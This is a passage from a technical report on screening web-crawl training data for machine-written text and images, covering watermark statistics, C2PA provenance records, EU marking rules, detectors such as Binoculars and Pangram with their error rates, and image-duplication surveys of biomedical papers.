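Both rates are far below the 1% assumed for the detector in the last section. At 3 in 100,000, a watermark test would wrongly flag about 27,000 of 900 million human pages, compared with 9 million for the detector. Even if only 0.1% of a billion pages were watermarked, about 97% of the test's flags would be right if it found nearly all of those pages, compared with 8% for the detector.

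The calculation rests on assumptions that web pages can violate. A repeated phrase always gets the same colours, so a human-written page can score high if its menus and footers repeat a phrase that happens to have favoured colours. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. Testing for several providers' marks also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 keys and a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 for each, up to 6 human pages in 10,000 would trigger at least one alarm, unless the screener raises the thresholds. The calculation also assumes that writers don't know the colouring rule, so it doesn't apply to someone who has worked out part of the rule and wants human text to look marked.

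### Short and predictable text

The signal grows with the square root of the length. With γ at 0.25, a text with a fixed share of green tokens gets these scores:

| Tokens in the text | z if 45% are green | z if 30% are green |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,200 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

A strongly marked text reaches the threshold at 75 tokens, and a weakly marked one at 1,200. A two-line forum reply will therefore almost always pass as unmarked.

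The watermark is stronger where the model had more choice about the next token. Suppose δ is 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely, the model picks the green one 88% of the time with the watermark. But if the red token had a 99% probability, as "Obama" might after "Barack", the model still picks it 93% of the time, so the watermark barely changes predictable passages.

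Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 texts of 200 tokens for each setting, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small language model. With γ at 0.25 and δ at 2, the test caught 99.4% of them at the threshold of 4. It raised no false alarms, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000, so that figure rests on the calculation. Most of the misses were predictable texts. One, a news story the model had reproduced almost word for word, scored −1.1. Another, an ice-hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, scored 2.4. Two passages where the model had more freedom in its choice of words scored about 12 and 13. A model with more predictable word choices than OPT-1.3B would leave a weaker mark at the same setting.

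A provider can strengthen the mark by raising δ, but the model then picks more words that would otherwise have been unlikely. In the same tests, a δ of 1 gave 72.9% detection, and a δ of 5 gave 100%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the effect on the writing with perplexity, which is higher when another language model rates the text as less likely. They found that very strong marks on short texts could distort the writing. They could reduce this distortion by having the model explore several candidate continuations and keep the best, which takes more computing.

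### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this trade-off on average. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off as in a knockout tournament. For each round, it uses the key and the few preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score, such as 0 or 1. The token with the higher score wins each pairing, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the last round goes into the text.

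Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would fit equally well. The model gives each word a probability of 50%, and a single-round tournament draws two candidates from those probabilities. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 75%. If the scores are reversed, its probability is 25%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. These cases average out at 50%, the model's original probability for the word.

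Someone with the key looks up the scores of the words in the text. In unmarked text, half of the scores are 1. In this example, the winner scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, and further rounds add more scores per word. If the model gives a word a 99% probability, both candidates are that word 98% of the time, so the tournament rarely affects the choice. Anthropic, whose Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, therefore warns that the mark is sparse in factual passages, in most code, and in text that Claude has only proofread.

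According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has a second mode that gives up some quality for a stronger watermark. Google tested the mode that preserves quality on about 20 million live responses from its chatbot Gemini. It served a watermarked model to part of its traffic and found no statistically significant difference between users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of that model and the unmarked one. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also found no difference in quality.

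That is good evidence that ordinary users won't notice the mark, though thumbs-up ratings are poorly suited to detecting small losses on hard tasks. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites studies of various watermarks that found weaker performance on later tasks and poorer instruction-following. The green-list approach also has versions meant to keep average probabilities unchanged, such as *BiMark* (2025), which uses a coin flip to decide which list's probabilities to raise.

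### After editing, translation and quotation

Editing weakens a mark in proportion to the number of words changed. Each replaced token loses its own colour and disturbs the splits for the tokens that follow. If rewording leaves half of the blackcurrant text as the chatbot wrote it, the expected green share falls from 45% to 35%, and z falls from 6.5 to 3.3, which is under the threshold. A 1,000-token article that was half reworded would still have a z of 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out a worst case for a variant that allows only green tokens. An editor who knew the rule could change 200 of 1,000 tokens, and z would still be 6.3.

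These are calculations, and real rewriting doesn't fall evenly across a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation among the ways text can lose its mark, but gives no detection rates. A screener with access to a detector could measure these rates by generating marked text, processing it in ways common on the web, and counting how much of it the detector still finds.

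Translation can also create a watermark. When Claude translates a person's Finnish gardening article into English, it chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the facts and argument are still the person's. A developer who needs more Finnish gardening advice may want to keep the page, while one collecting samples of natural English would not. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

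Marked text is harder to detect when it is quoted inside a longer page. If the 200 marked tokens sit in a human-written page of 2,000, the whole page gets a z of only about 2. Testing the page in ten blocks of 200 would find them if one block lined up reasonably well with the quotation, but it also gives a human-written page ten chances to trigger a false alarm. At a threshold of 4, the page's false-positive rate would rise to about 3 in 10,000, which is still low.

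### Image watermarks and origin records

A text watermark has to be added while the model is writing, because changing words afterwards would change the meaning. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains that an image watermark goes into the finished picture. The software makes small changes to the pixels that people don't notice, and a matching detector looks for them. If that detector is a trained neural network, its false-positive rate has to be measured on a large set of unmarked pictures, because there is no vocabulary split from which to calculate it.

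Files can also carry an origin record. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called Content Credentials. The camera or program that produces a picture records what it did, computes a hash of the contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the signed one.

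Origin records are much more practical for screening than watermarks because checking them requires no secret, so a developer can check every file in a collection on its own machines. Because camera manufacturers use the same standard, a record can also be evidence that a picture is not synthetic, which a watermark never provides. But a valid signature only shows which device or program handled the file, not that the scene was real. A record from Claude may mean only that someone used Claude to convert a photograph to another format.

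The main weakness of the record is that it is stored alongside the picture and is easily lost. Anthropic says that format conversion, re-saving and screenshots can remove it, but doesn't say how often each happens. Whether the record survives an upload depends on how the receiving website handles metadata, so a screener would have to test the sites that matter most by uploading signed files and fetching them again with the crawler. A developer's curation pipeline can also destroy records if it shrinks and re-encodes pictures before anyone checks them, so the check belongs immediately after the download.

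According to TechYes' *Openai synthid content credentials c2pa expansion*, OpenAI now adds both Google's SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface. OpenAI reasons that a watermark can survive a screenshot, while metadata can hold more information. This is plausible, but it is a vendor's claim without error rates.

### Marking duties in December 2026

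The European Union has the broadest requirement to mark generated content. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has just passed, so they must now comply too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

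A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 and show by other means that its measures are adequate. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

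*EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, summarises the final text of the code. The code generally calls for two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only one layer, since it can't carry metadata, and passages under 200 tokens need none. That limit makes statistical sense, because 200 tokens was enough for the green-list test to catch nearly all watermarked text at a moderate setting. But it exempts most comments, product reviews and short answers, which are plentiful in a crawl.

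The duty also doesn't require labels on content published before the rules applied, according to FEDIL. The Olmo 3 collection ends with crawls from late 2024, so European enforcement won't add marks to the synthetic pages in it.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, call for visible labels on many kinds of generated content and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026. The act does not cover text. Both laws are less useful than the European one for screening web text, because copying a sentence from a generated file into a web page leaves the file's metadata behind.

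### Who can run the tests

Reading a text watermark requires only hashing and counting, which takes far less computing than running Open Pangram over a crawl. But a screener usually lacks the key, which the provider has to keep secret because someone who knew it could identify the green words and avoid them.

Developers with their own watermark keys can screen for their own models' output. Google can check a new crawl for Gemini's watermark, and Anthropic can check for Claude's, but neither can read the other's. A smaller developer training its first model can't read any of them without help.

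Anthropic's detector was in private preview in early December 2026. It was open to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to selected businesses that need to check marks on their own Claude output. A company screening a training set would not qualify unless it counted as a researcher. The code of practice requires detection to be free in principle, but Freshfields lists only regulators, journalists, researchers and similar bodies as guaranteed access without volume limits. The law firm PLMJ adds that the code reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists, as one of the less reliable methods.

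Access to watermark detectors may improve on 2 February 2027, when the code requires providers to make their detectors work together. They can do so through a common interface that routes each query to the right detector, a readable "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable. The press-standards body IPTC expects this to allow third-party tools that check images automatically. Fact-checkers now have to upload images by hand to one provider after another. However, the code doesn't appear to oblige providers to check a billion web pages for a competitor, and they may refuse.

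Testing without the key is not a realistic substitute. Desyatirikov tried the easier task of finding out whether a whole model is watermarked, using as many of its answers as he liked. In the published test he used, the model copies a sentence ending in a string of digits and then chooses one of four words. If the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the choice in the same direction across many different sentences. The test worked on a small model he had watermarked himself, but in ten configurations it never detected the watermark on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked.

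A detail of SynthID-Text may explain this. To avoid repetition, the software switches the watermark off when a sequence of preceding tokens occurs a second time. If it also counts sequences in the user's prompt, a test that asks the model to copy digits from the prompt examines text that carries no watermark. Desyatirikov showed that this happens in the small model, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works the same way.

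A redesigned test, with almost 5,000 usable answers, found a large shift on Fable and very little on two sibling models that were not yet marked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. An unmarked model from another family showed a shift just as large. After Anthropic began marking the siblings, one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests, which favours the watermark explanation. A screener who has only a single page and cannot question its author has much less evidence.

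Whether a model's text is marked also depends on when it was generated. Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September 2026, and Desyatirikov found both listed as marked by 8 November. By December the list covered 19 Claude models. For six older ones, the mark may be unreliable when a customer changes the settings that control how varied the output is. People who generate pages in bulk through the API, whose text a screener would most want to detect, can change those settings.

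Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained network for anyone to run, leave a larger gap. Watermarks like SynthID-Text operate in the software that picks the tokens, outside the network, so a user who runs the model with ordinary software gets unmarked text without removing anything. A maker could instead train the network itself to produce the watermark. The first draft of the European code suggested building marks into the weights of open models this way, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened the requirements for model-level marking. Anyone producing planted data has good reason to choose an unmarked model.

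A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the page. Suppose models wrote 30% of a collection and a third of that text carries a mark that the screener can read. Even a perfect test would remove only 10 of every 100 pages, and models would have written 20 of the remaining 90, or 22%. Finding those 20 would require detectors that don't rely on marks. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European code makes detectors for content that has lost its mark optional because its drafters judged them not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards.

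### Traces in a trained model

Watermarked text that gets past screening can still be detected later through its effect on the model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls the trace that generated text leaves in a model trained on it "radioactivity". Watermarked text contains certain word combinations slightly more often than ordinary text does. A model trained on it develops a slight preference for the same combinations, even without the key or any other information about the watermark.

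To test for this, someone with the original key has the trained model write a large amount of text and counts the green tokens, as they would for a page. Here, though, the tester can collect as much text as needed. If γ is 0.25 and 26% of the model's output is green, z is only 1.0 for 2,000 tokens, which is unremarkable, but 23 for a million. The tester must again count repeated sequences only once, or phrases the model uses often could produce a high score by themselves.

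The paper found that watermarked text used in fine-tuning, the shorter training stage that adapts a finished model to a task, leaves a trace in the model strong enough to identify the use of that text with high confidence. Without a watermark, detecting that a model had trained on another model's output was difficult in the most realistic situations. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) develops the statistics further, with separate tests for models that inherit all of the watermark's pattern and models that inherit only part of it.

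The test for watermark traces in a trained model is meant for a company that suspects a rival of training on its output without permission. A developer can use the same test to audit its own screening if it holds the watermark key or the key's owner cooperates. A positive result shows that watermarked text got into the training data, but it doesn't identify the pages. To narrow the search, the developer could train small models on separate portions of the data and test each one. They should all start from a model that tests negative, since one that had already learned from watermarked text would pass the trace on whatever the new data contained.

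## Scoring text that carries no watermark

Most machine-written pages in a crawl have no watermark that a screener can read, so screeners have to judge the wording, using either zero-shot or supervised detectors. Zero-shot detectors, such as Binoculars, use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable a page is, and need no examples of machine writing. Supervised detectors, such as Open Pangram, are classifiers that learn the difference from many samples of human and machine text. Binoculars and Open Pangram fail on different kinds of page.

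### Predictability as evidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average improbability of the tokens that actually appear in a text of L tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a token with a 60% probability adds 0.51 to the sum, and one with a 10% probability adds 2.30. Language models mostly write text that other language models also rate as probable, so a low value suggests that a machine wrote the text.

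Log-perplexity alone is a poor detector because it depends on a text's subject as well as on who or what wrote it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes those words likely, but a detector is given only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" are a very unlikely pair. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 under the Falcon language model, well above the average for human text, so a cut-off on log-perplexity would have classified it as human.

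One early method compares a text with slightly reworded versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, found that text sampled from a model tends to lie near a local peak of that model's probability function. Small rewordings therefore usually make machine text less probable, but can make human text more or less probable. DetectGPT uses a second model to produce the rewordings, often 100 of them, and measures the average drop in probability. Processing so many rewordings per text makes it far too slow for a crawl. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* that it also works best with access to the model that wrote the text, which a screener can rarely identify.

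Fast-DetectGPT replaced the rewordings with a comparison that takes less computation. At each position, it keeps the original preceding text and draws alternative tokens from the model's predictions. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the text being tested is more probable than the alternatives. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, calculated a score of this kind for 5,400 pairs of texts. The score averaged 1.43 for machine text and about zero for human text.

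### How Binoculars works

Binoculars also compares a text with what a model would have expected, but it uses two closely related models. By default these are Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the first that its makers trained further to follow instructions. The score is a ratio:

score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The numerator is the log-perplexity of the page under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator uses the same page but ignores which token comes next. At each position, it takes all of Falcon-7B's predictions and calculates how improbable they are, on average, under Falcon-7B-Instruct:

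log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ (over positions) Σ (over possible tokens) p₁(token) × log p₂(token)

Here p₁ is Falcon-7B's probability and p₂ is Falcon-7B-Instruct's. The two models must divide text into the same tokens, or the sum is meaningless.

Suppose a page begins "Prune blackcurrants in", and both models give "winter" a probability of 60%, "autumn" 30% and "March" 10%. The average improbability is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. If the next word is "winter", it adds 0.51 to the numerator, which is 57% of the average. "March" would add 2.30, more than two and a half times the average. A page that consistently uses the most likely word therefore has a ratio well below 1. Hans and colleagues found that human text averages around 1 and strings of random tokens about 1.35.

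The capybara passage had a Binoculars score of 0.73 and a log-perplexity of 2.20, which implies a log-cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The models' predictions for the passage were therefore less predictable than its actual wording. Binoculars flags any text that scores below its published threshold of 0.901, so the passage would have needed a log-perplexity above about 2.7 to pass as human. DetectGPT misclassified the same passage as human, scoring it 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17.

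The documentation for the *Binoculars* software says that its fixed threshold comes from a pair of Falcon models, so anyone who substitutes other models has to find a new threshold. Newer models don't necessarily improve detection. When Visokay and colleagues tried a pair of Qwen2.5 models, the AUC on English text was only 0.702.

Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught more than 90% of text from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They tested it on news, stories and student essays. On RAID, which covers many more generators, Binoculars caught 73% at a much looser threshold.

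### Learning from matched pairs

Supervised detectors learn from matched pairs of human and machine text, so that they pick up style instead of topic. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs makes its pairs. For each human document, a language model writes a "mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the restaurant's name, the number of stars and the word count. The developers also delete phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the classifier could otherwise identify machine text from them alone.

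Adding more pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples for each kind of text, because the classifier already found nearly all of them easy. Emi and Spero therefore searched for difficult human documents, a method called hard negative mining:

1. Train a first classifier on a random sample of human documents and their mirrors.
2. Run it on a pool of about 28 million documents that people wrote in 2021 or earlier. Every flag is a false positive.
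3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives from each kind of text, write a mirror for each, and add both to the training data.
4. Train again, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The false-positive rate on held-out documents fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. Across 900 million human-written pages, that would reduce wrongful removals from about 21 million to 180,000. However, the held-out documents came from the same sources as the training data, and unfamiliar kinds of text are harder to classify. On Enron emails, the rate was 0.8% when the training data contained no email.

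This classifier nearly always gave a score close to 0 or 1, which suits pages written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. But many people write a draft and then ask a chatbot to improve it. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that scores how much a model has edited a text. They collected human-written reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash either write a mirror of the original or edit it. The editing instructions came from a list of 303, such as "Make this more descriptive".

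Each edited text then needed a target score for the detector to learn. Thai and colleagues converted both versions to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style, and measured the distance between them. A distance of 0.03 or less gets a target of 0, because the change is trivial. A distance of 0.15 or more gets a target of 1, because the model has in effect rewritten the text. Distances in between scale evenly:

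target = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A distance of 0.09 therefore gives a target of 0.5, which means that the edit moved the text halfway to a full rewrite, not that a model wrote half of the words. The detector learns to predict the target from the edited version alone, since a screener never has the original draft. The best version of the detector estimates the probability that a text belongs in each of four bands of editing, then averages the bands, weighted by those probabilities.

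Three people who read a lot of machine text judged which of two edited versions a model had changed more. Their agreement with the distance measure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the target is a reasonable but rough approximation of what readers notice. The detector also responds to the right kind of change, since one round of machine editing raised the average score of human text by 0.38 but barely affected the score of text a model had written.

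*MixDetect* (2026) scores each word for machine editing, which could help a screener find an edited passage in a long page. Its total scores closely track EditLens scores, with a rank correlation of up to 0.939, and hardly change when one person edits another's text. Gromadzki and colleagues trained detectors to label every token and reached 99.6% accuracy on text from 21 models. That figure is close to a best case because the test texts came from the same collections and generators as the training texts.

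### Error rates at a fixed threshold

Visokay and colleagues compared five detectors. They set each open detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark human text, with one threshold for English and another for all other languages. For Pangram 4, the commercial detector, they used the labels it returns. The figures give the share of machine text each detector caught. "Co-written" refers to 258 English essays and scientific texts that people wrote with help from a current model. Pangram 4's figure for these is calculated from the study's counts of overlapping flags.

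| Detector | Method | Non-English machine text | Co-written English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | Supervised, commercial | 70.8% | About 93% |
| Open Pangram | Supervised, EditLens on a 3-billion-parameter model | 36.3% | 94.2% |
| Binoculars with Qwen2.5 | Zero-shot | 27.6% | Not tested |
| Binoculars with Falcon | Zero-shot | 15.1% | 34.1% |
| EditLens on RoBERTa-large | Supervised, 355 million parameters | 0.5% | Not tested |

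None of the open detectors is good enough to clean a multilingual corpus. Binoculars flagged an average of 15.1% of machine-written pages across eight non-English languages, so deleting every page it flagged would leave about 85% of the machine-written ones in the corpus. Hans and colleagues had found the same pattern of few false alarms and many misses in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, and suspected that the Falcon models were too weak in those languages. More than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' crawl sample were in languages that none of their test sets covered.

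Developers report much better results on their own tests. Emi and Spero reported accuracy of at least 98.1% in each of seven languages, on reviews, Wikipedia articles and news. They generated the machine-written half of that test with the same mirroring method they used for training. The multilingual benchmark includes student essays, scientific papers and social media posts, and its makers prompted the generators differently. A screener's corpus probably resembles the benchmark more than it resembles the mirrored text.

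False positives depend on the page too. Visokay and colleagues ran the two main open detectors on English pages that Common Crawl captured before 2022, where practically every flag is wrong:

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars with Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| On .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
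| On .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| On .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English mixed with another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Binoculars is the safer choice for long pages and Open Pangram for short ones. Pangram 4 was far better than either, flagging 2 of 20,100 old pages across all languages. Pangram Labs gave the researchers free use of it but had no say in the study.

A detector set to a very low false-positive rate may miss more machine-written text in unusual genres. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical writing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pangram 4's own labels, which have a false-positive rate of 0.004% according to its technical report, identified only 32.4% of machine-written proofs from text extracted from a PDF. Resetting the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% raised detection to 65.6% in one comparison and 87.1% in another. SnapJudge's own detector,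 which can read an image of the page, caught over 90% in both. Its developers chose the test, but the advice to recalibrate for each genre holds whichever detector is better.

Commercial detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), some of whose authors work for Pangram Labs, ran the rival detector GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero cleared 108 of the 500 that an earlier version of Pangram had flagged, and flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had cleared. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote those articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. But a developer's choice of detector could determine whether about one in five of the articles Pangram flagged are kept or removed.

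Like RAID, the multilingual benchmark mostly contains text from models released around 2023, so sensitivity on text from current models may be different.

### Time and money

Binoculars runs two models with 7 billion parameters each, and Open Pangram runs one with 3 billion, which explains most of the difference in speed. At an average of 500 tokens per page, one worker would need about 18 hours to score a billion tokens (2 million pages) with Open Pangram and 52 hours with Binoculars. For the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication in the Olmo pipeline, 1,000 workers would need about four days with Open Pangram and eleven with Binoculars.

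Because Pangram 4 bills by the word, Visokay and colleagues ran it on only 670 old pages from each crawl and cut every page off at 750 words.

Training a detector is relatively inexpensive. Thai and colleagues spent roughly $530 generating their dataset and trained their largest model in about eight hours on eight graphics processors. A developer could therefore retrain the open model on pages from its own pipeline, including old pages that the model wrongly flags. This form of hard negative mining might remove many of the false alarms that come from web templates.

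### Finding the errors in an audit

A detector can have a low overall error rate because it works well on most pages, yet do very badly on a few kinds. To find those kinds, a screener can take the false alarms from the calibration on old pages and sort them by site, length, language and genre, and can also read a few hundred flagged pages from the new crawl.

Formulaic prose, such as licences, legal notices and product descriptions, is predictable whoever wrote it. So are famous texts that a model has seen many times. The US Constitution has a Binoculars score of 0.76, close to that of the capybara passage, and Binoculars flagged 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They note that flagging such texts may be acceptable when looking for plagiarism but not when cleaning a training set, because the Constitution would be removed.

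Guo and colleagues traced part of the problem to stock phrases such as "We propose an efficient framework", which people and models both use. These phrases dominate an average over the whole text. In one test on news text, human and machine writing differed 3.5 times as much at the least probable tokens as at the most probable ones. Guo and colleagues' detector therefore scores only the least probable part of each text.

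In an audit, this error appears as flagged pages that cluster on a few sites or share the same sentences. A screener can remove repeated passages before scoring and compare each site's flag rate with its past rate. If the detector flags 20% of a shop's pages from 2019 and 20% of its pages from 2026, the 2026 flags are not evidence of machine writing.

**Second-language writers.** People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which can look machine-made. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Later detectors did much better. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners as human-written, and correcting the grammar made no difference. Pangram's 2024 classifier flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907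 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities.

The TOEFL result is weak evidence by itself, since zero errors in 91 essays is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The larger collections make a serious bias in that classifier unlikely. But Emi and Spero's training pool included 165,000 examples of second-language writing, while the four kinds of text used to train Open Pangram include no such collection. Anyone using the open model should test it on learners' essays from before 2022. If the false-positive rate is higher than for other writers, they can raise the threshold for similar pages or exempt those pages from automatic removal.

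**Code.** Hans and colleagues did not test source code, and Thai and colleagues trained EditLens on prose. Programming languages allow few choices at many positions, so code written by a person can be highly predictable. Until someone measures the error rates on code, a score is weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. A high flag rate on old programming tutorials and software documentation would suggest that the detector is mistaking human code for synthetic text. The simplest precaution is to remove code blocks from a page and score the remaining prose. Files that contain only code need a separate detector, tested on old human-written programs.

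A zero-shot score is an average over tokens, so it varies more on short pages. Suppose the Binoculars score of human text has a mean of 1 and, on pages of 800 tokens, a standard deviation of 0.04. The threshold of 0.901 is then about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and about 0.7% of human pages fall below it. If the tokens vary independently, the standard deviation doubles on pages of 200 tokens, and 11% fall below the threshold. The measured share on real pages also rises, from 1.3% to 6.9%.

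Setting a separate threshold for each length band reduces false positives on short pages, but the detector then misses more short pages that are machine-written. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, so anything shorter should go unscored. Joining the comments in a thread gives the detector more text, but the score then applies to the whole thread, so it can't be used to tell which comments a model wrote.

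**Papers and scanned documents.** Converting a PDF to text can introduce errors that change the score. *SnapJudge* reports that character recognition can insert symbols typical of AI models into human-written text. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 warns of errors from PDF extraction and excludes reference lists from the detector's intended use. These lists are easy to cut before scoring. A screener can check whether extraction affects scores by scoring the same old papers from both their source files and their PDFs. If the scores differ, extraction caused the difference.

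**Human text that a model edited.** Whether a detector is wrong to flag this kind of text depends on what the developer wants to remove. For example, the gardening site's owner might write about thirty years of growing blackcurrants and have a chatbot tidy the prose. The page would contain observations that no model could supply, but some of the wording would be a model's. Open Pangram would probably flag it, and Binoculars probably wouldn't. Among the co-written texts, Binoculars flagged fewer than 50% of those in which a model had produced over 75% of the tokens. The Pangram detectors flagged at least 25% of the texts in which a model had produced less than 25% of the tokens.

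Light corrections affect EditLens scores less than heavier edits do. Thai and colleagues used the writing assistant Grammarly to apply nine of its standard edits to nearly 200 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" gave the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" gave the highest.

In an audit, AI-edited text shows up as a large group of mid-range scores. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the open EditLens scale at 0.16 and 0.63, with human text below, AI-edited text between and machine-written text above. The same paper found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in the human originals, and "consequently" 21 times as often. Such words are useful when reading a sample of flagged pages, but many people use them, so they are a poor reason to delete a page.

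A developer who wants to keep edited pages can remove only those in the top band. Thai and colleagues' best detector separated fully machine-written text from everything else with 96.4% accuracy, using a cut-off of 0.96. Different versions of EditLens use the scale differently, so the cut-off varies between them. Storing each page's score instead of a yes-or-no label lets the developer change the cut-off later without rescoring the corpus.

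Machine-translated text is harder to screen with a detector. The documentation for Pangram 4.1 says AI translations are outside the detector's scope, so a high score on a translated page may reflect only the machine translation, even if a person wrote the original. If the site links to the original, the screener can score that version or simply keep it in place of the translation.

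## Finding reused and edited images in scientific figures

Image-matching programs can catch a paper that presents one photograph as the result of two experiments, because two real experiments almost never produce the same pattern of specks, cells or smudges. Text detectors can't catch this kind of reuse. Image matching requires the original files, so developers who convert PDFs to text, as Olmo's developers did, have to check the figures before converting them.

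### What three people found by eye

The best-known survey, *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016), used almost no software. It covered 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, all containing the term "Western blot". A western blot is a laboratory image in which dark bands show the amount of a protein. Bik looked through the photographic images in every paper, and Casadevall and Fang independently reviewed each suspected case. They counted a paper only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of the papers Bik had picked out.

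They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%, and sorted these papers by the most serious problem in each:

- Plain duplication (29.4%): the same picture appears twice, labelled as different experiments.
- Duplication with repositioning (45.5%): two pictures overlap, but one is shifted, rotated or flipped.
- Duplication with alteration (25.1%): someone has copied bands, lanes or cells within a picture, or covered part of it with a patch.

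A plain duplicate is often an honest mistake, since it is easy to insert the wrong file. Repositioning or altering the duplicate takes more effort, so Bik and colleagues thought these cases somewhat more likely to be misconduct.

The share of papers with duplicated images ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected images before publication, to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Duplications also appeared in 11.1% of 2,425 other papers by these papers' first and last authors, so a screener with limited time could start with other work by authors who already have one problematic paper.

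The true rate is probably higher than 3.8%, because the survey left out graphs and compared images only within the same paper. *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha) studied 2,078 retractions involving images and found reuse between different articles in 59.7% of them. Nobody can remember enough images to find such cases by eye in a large collection.

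### How a program finds a copy

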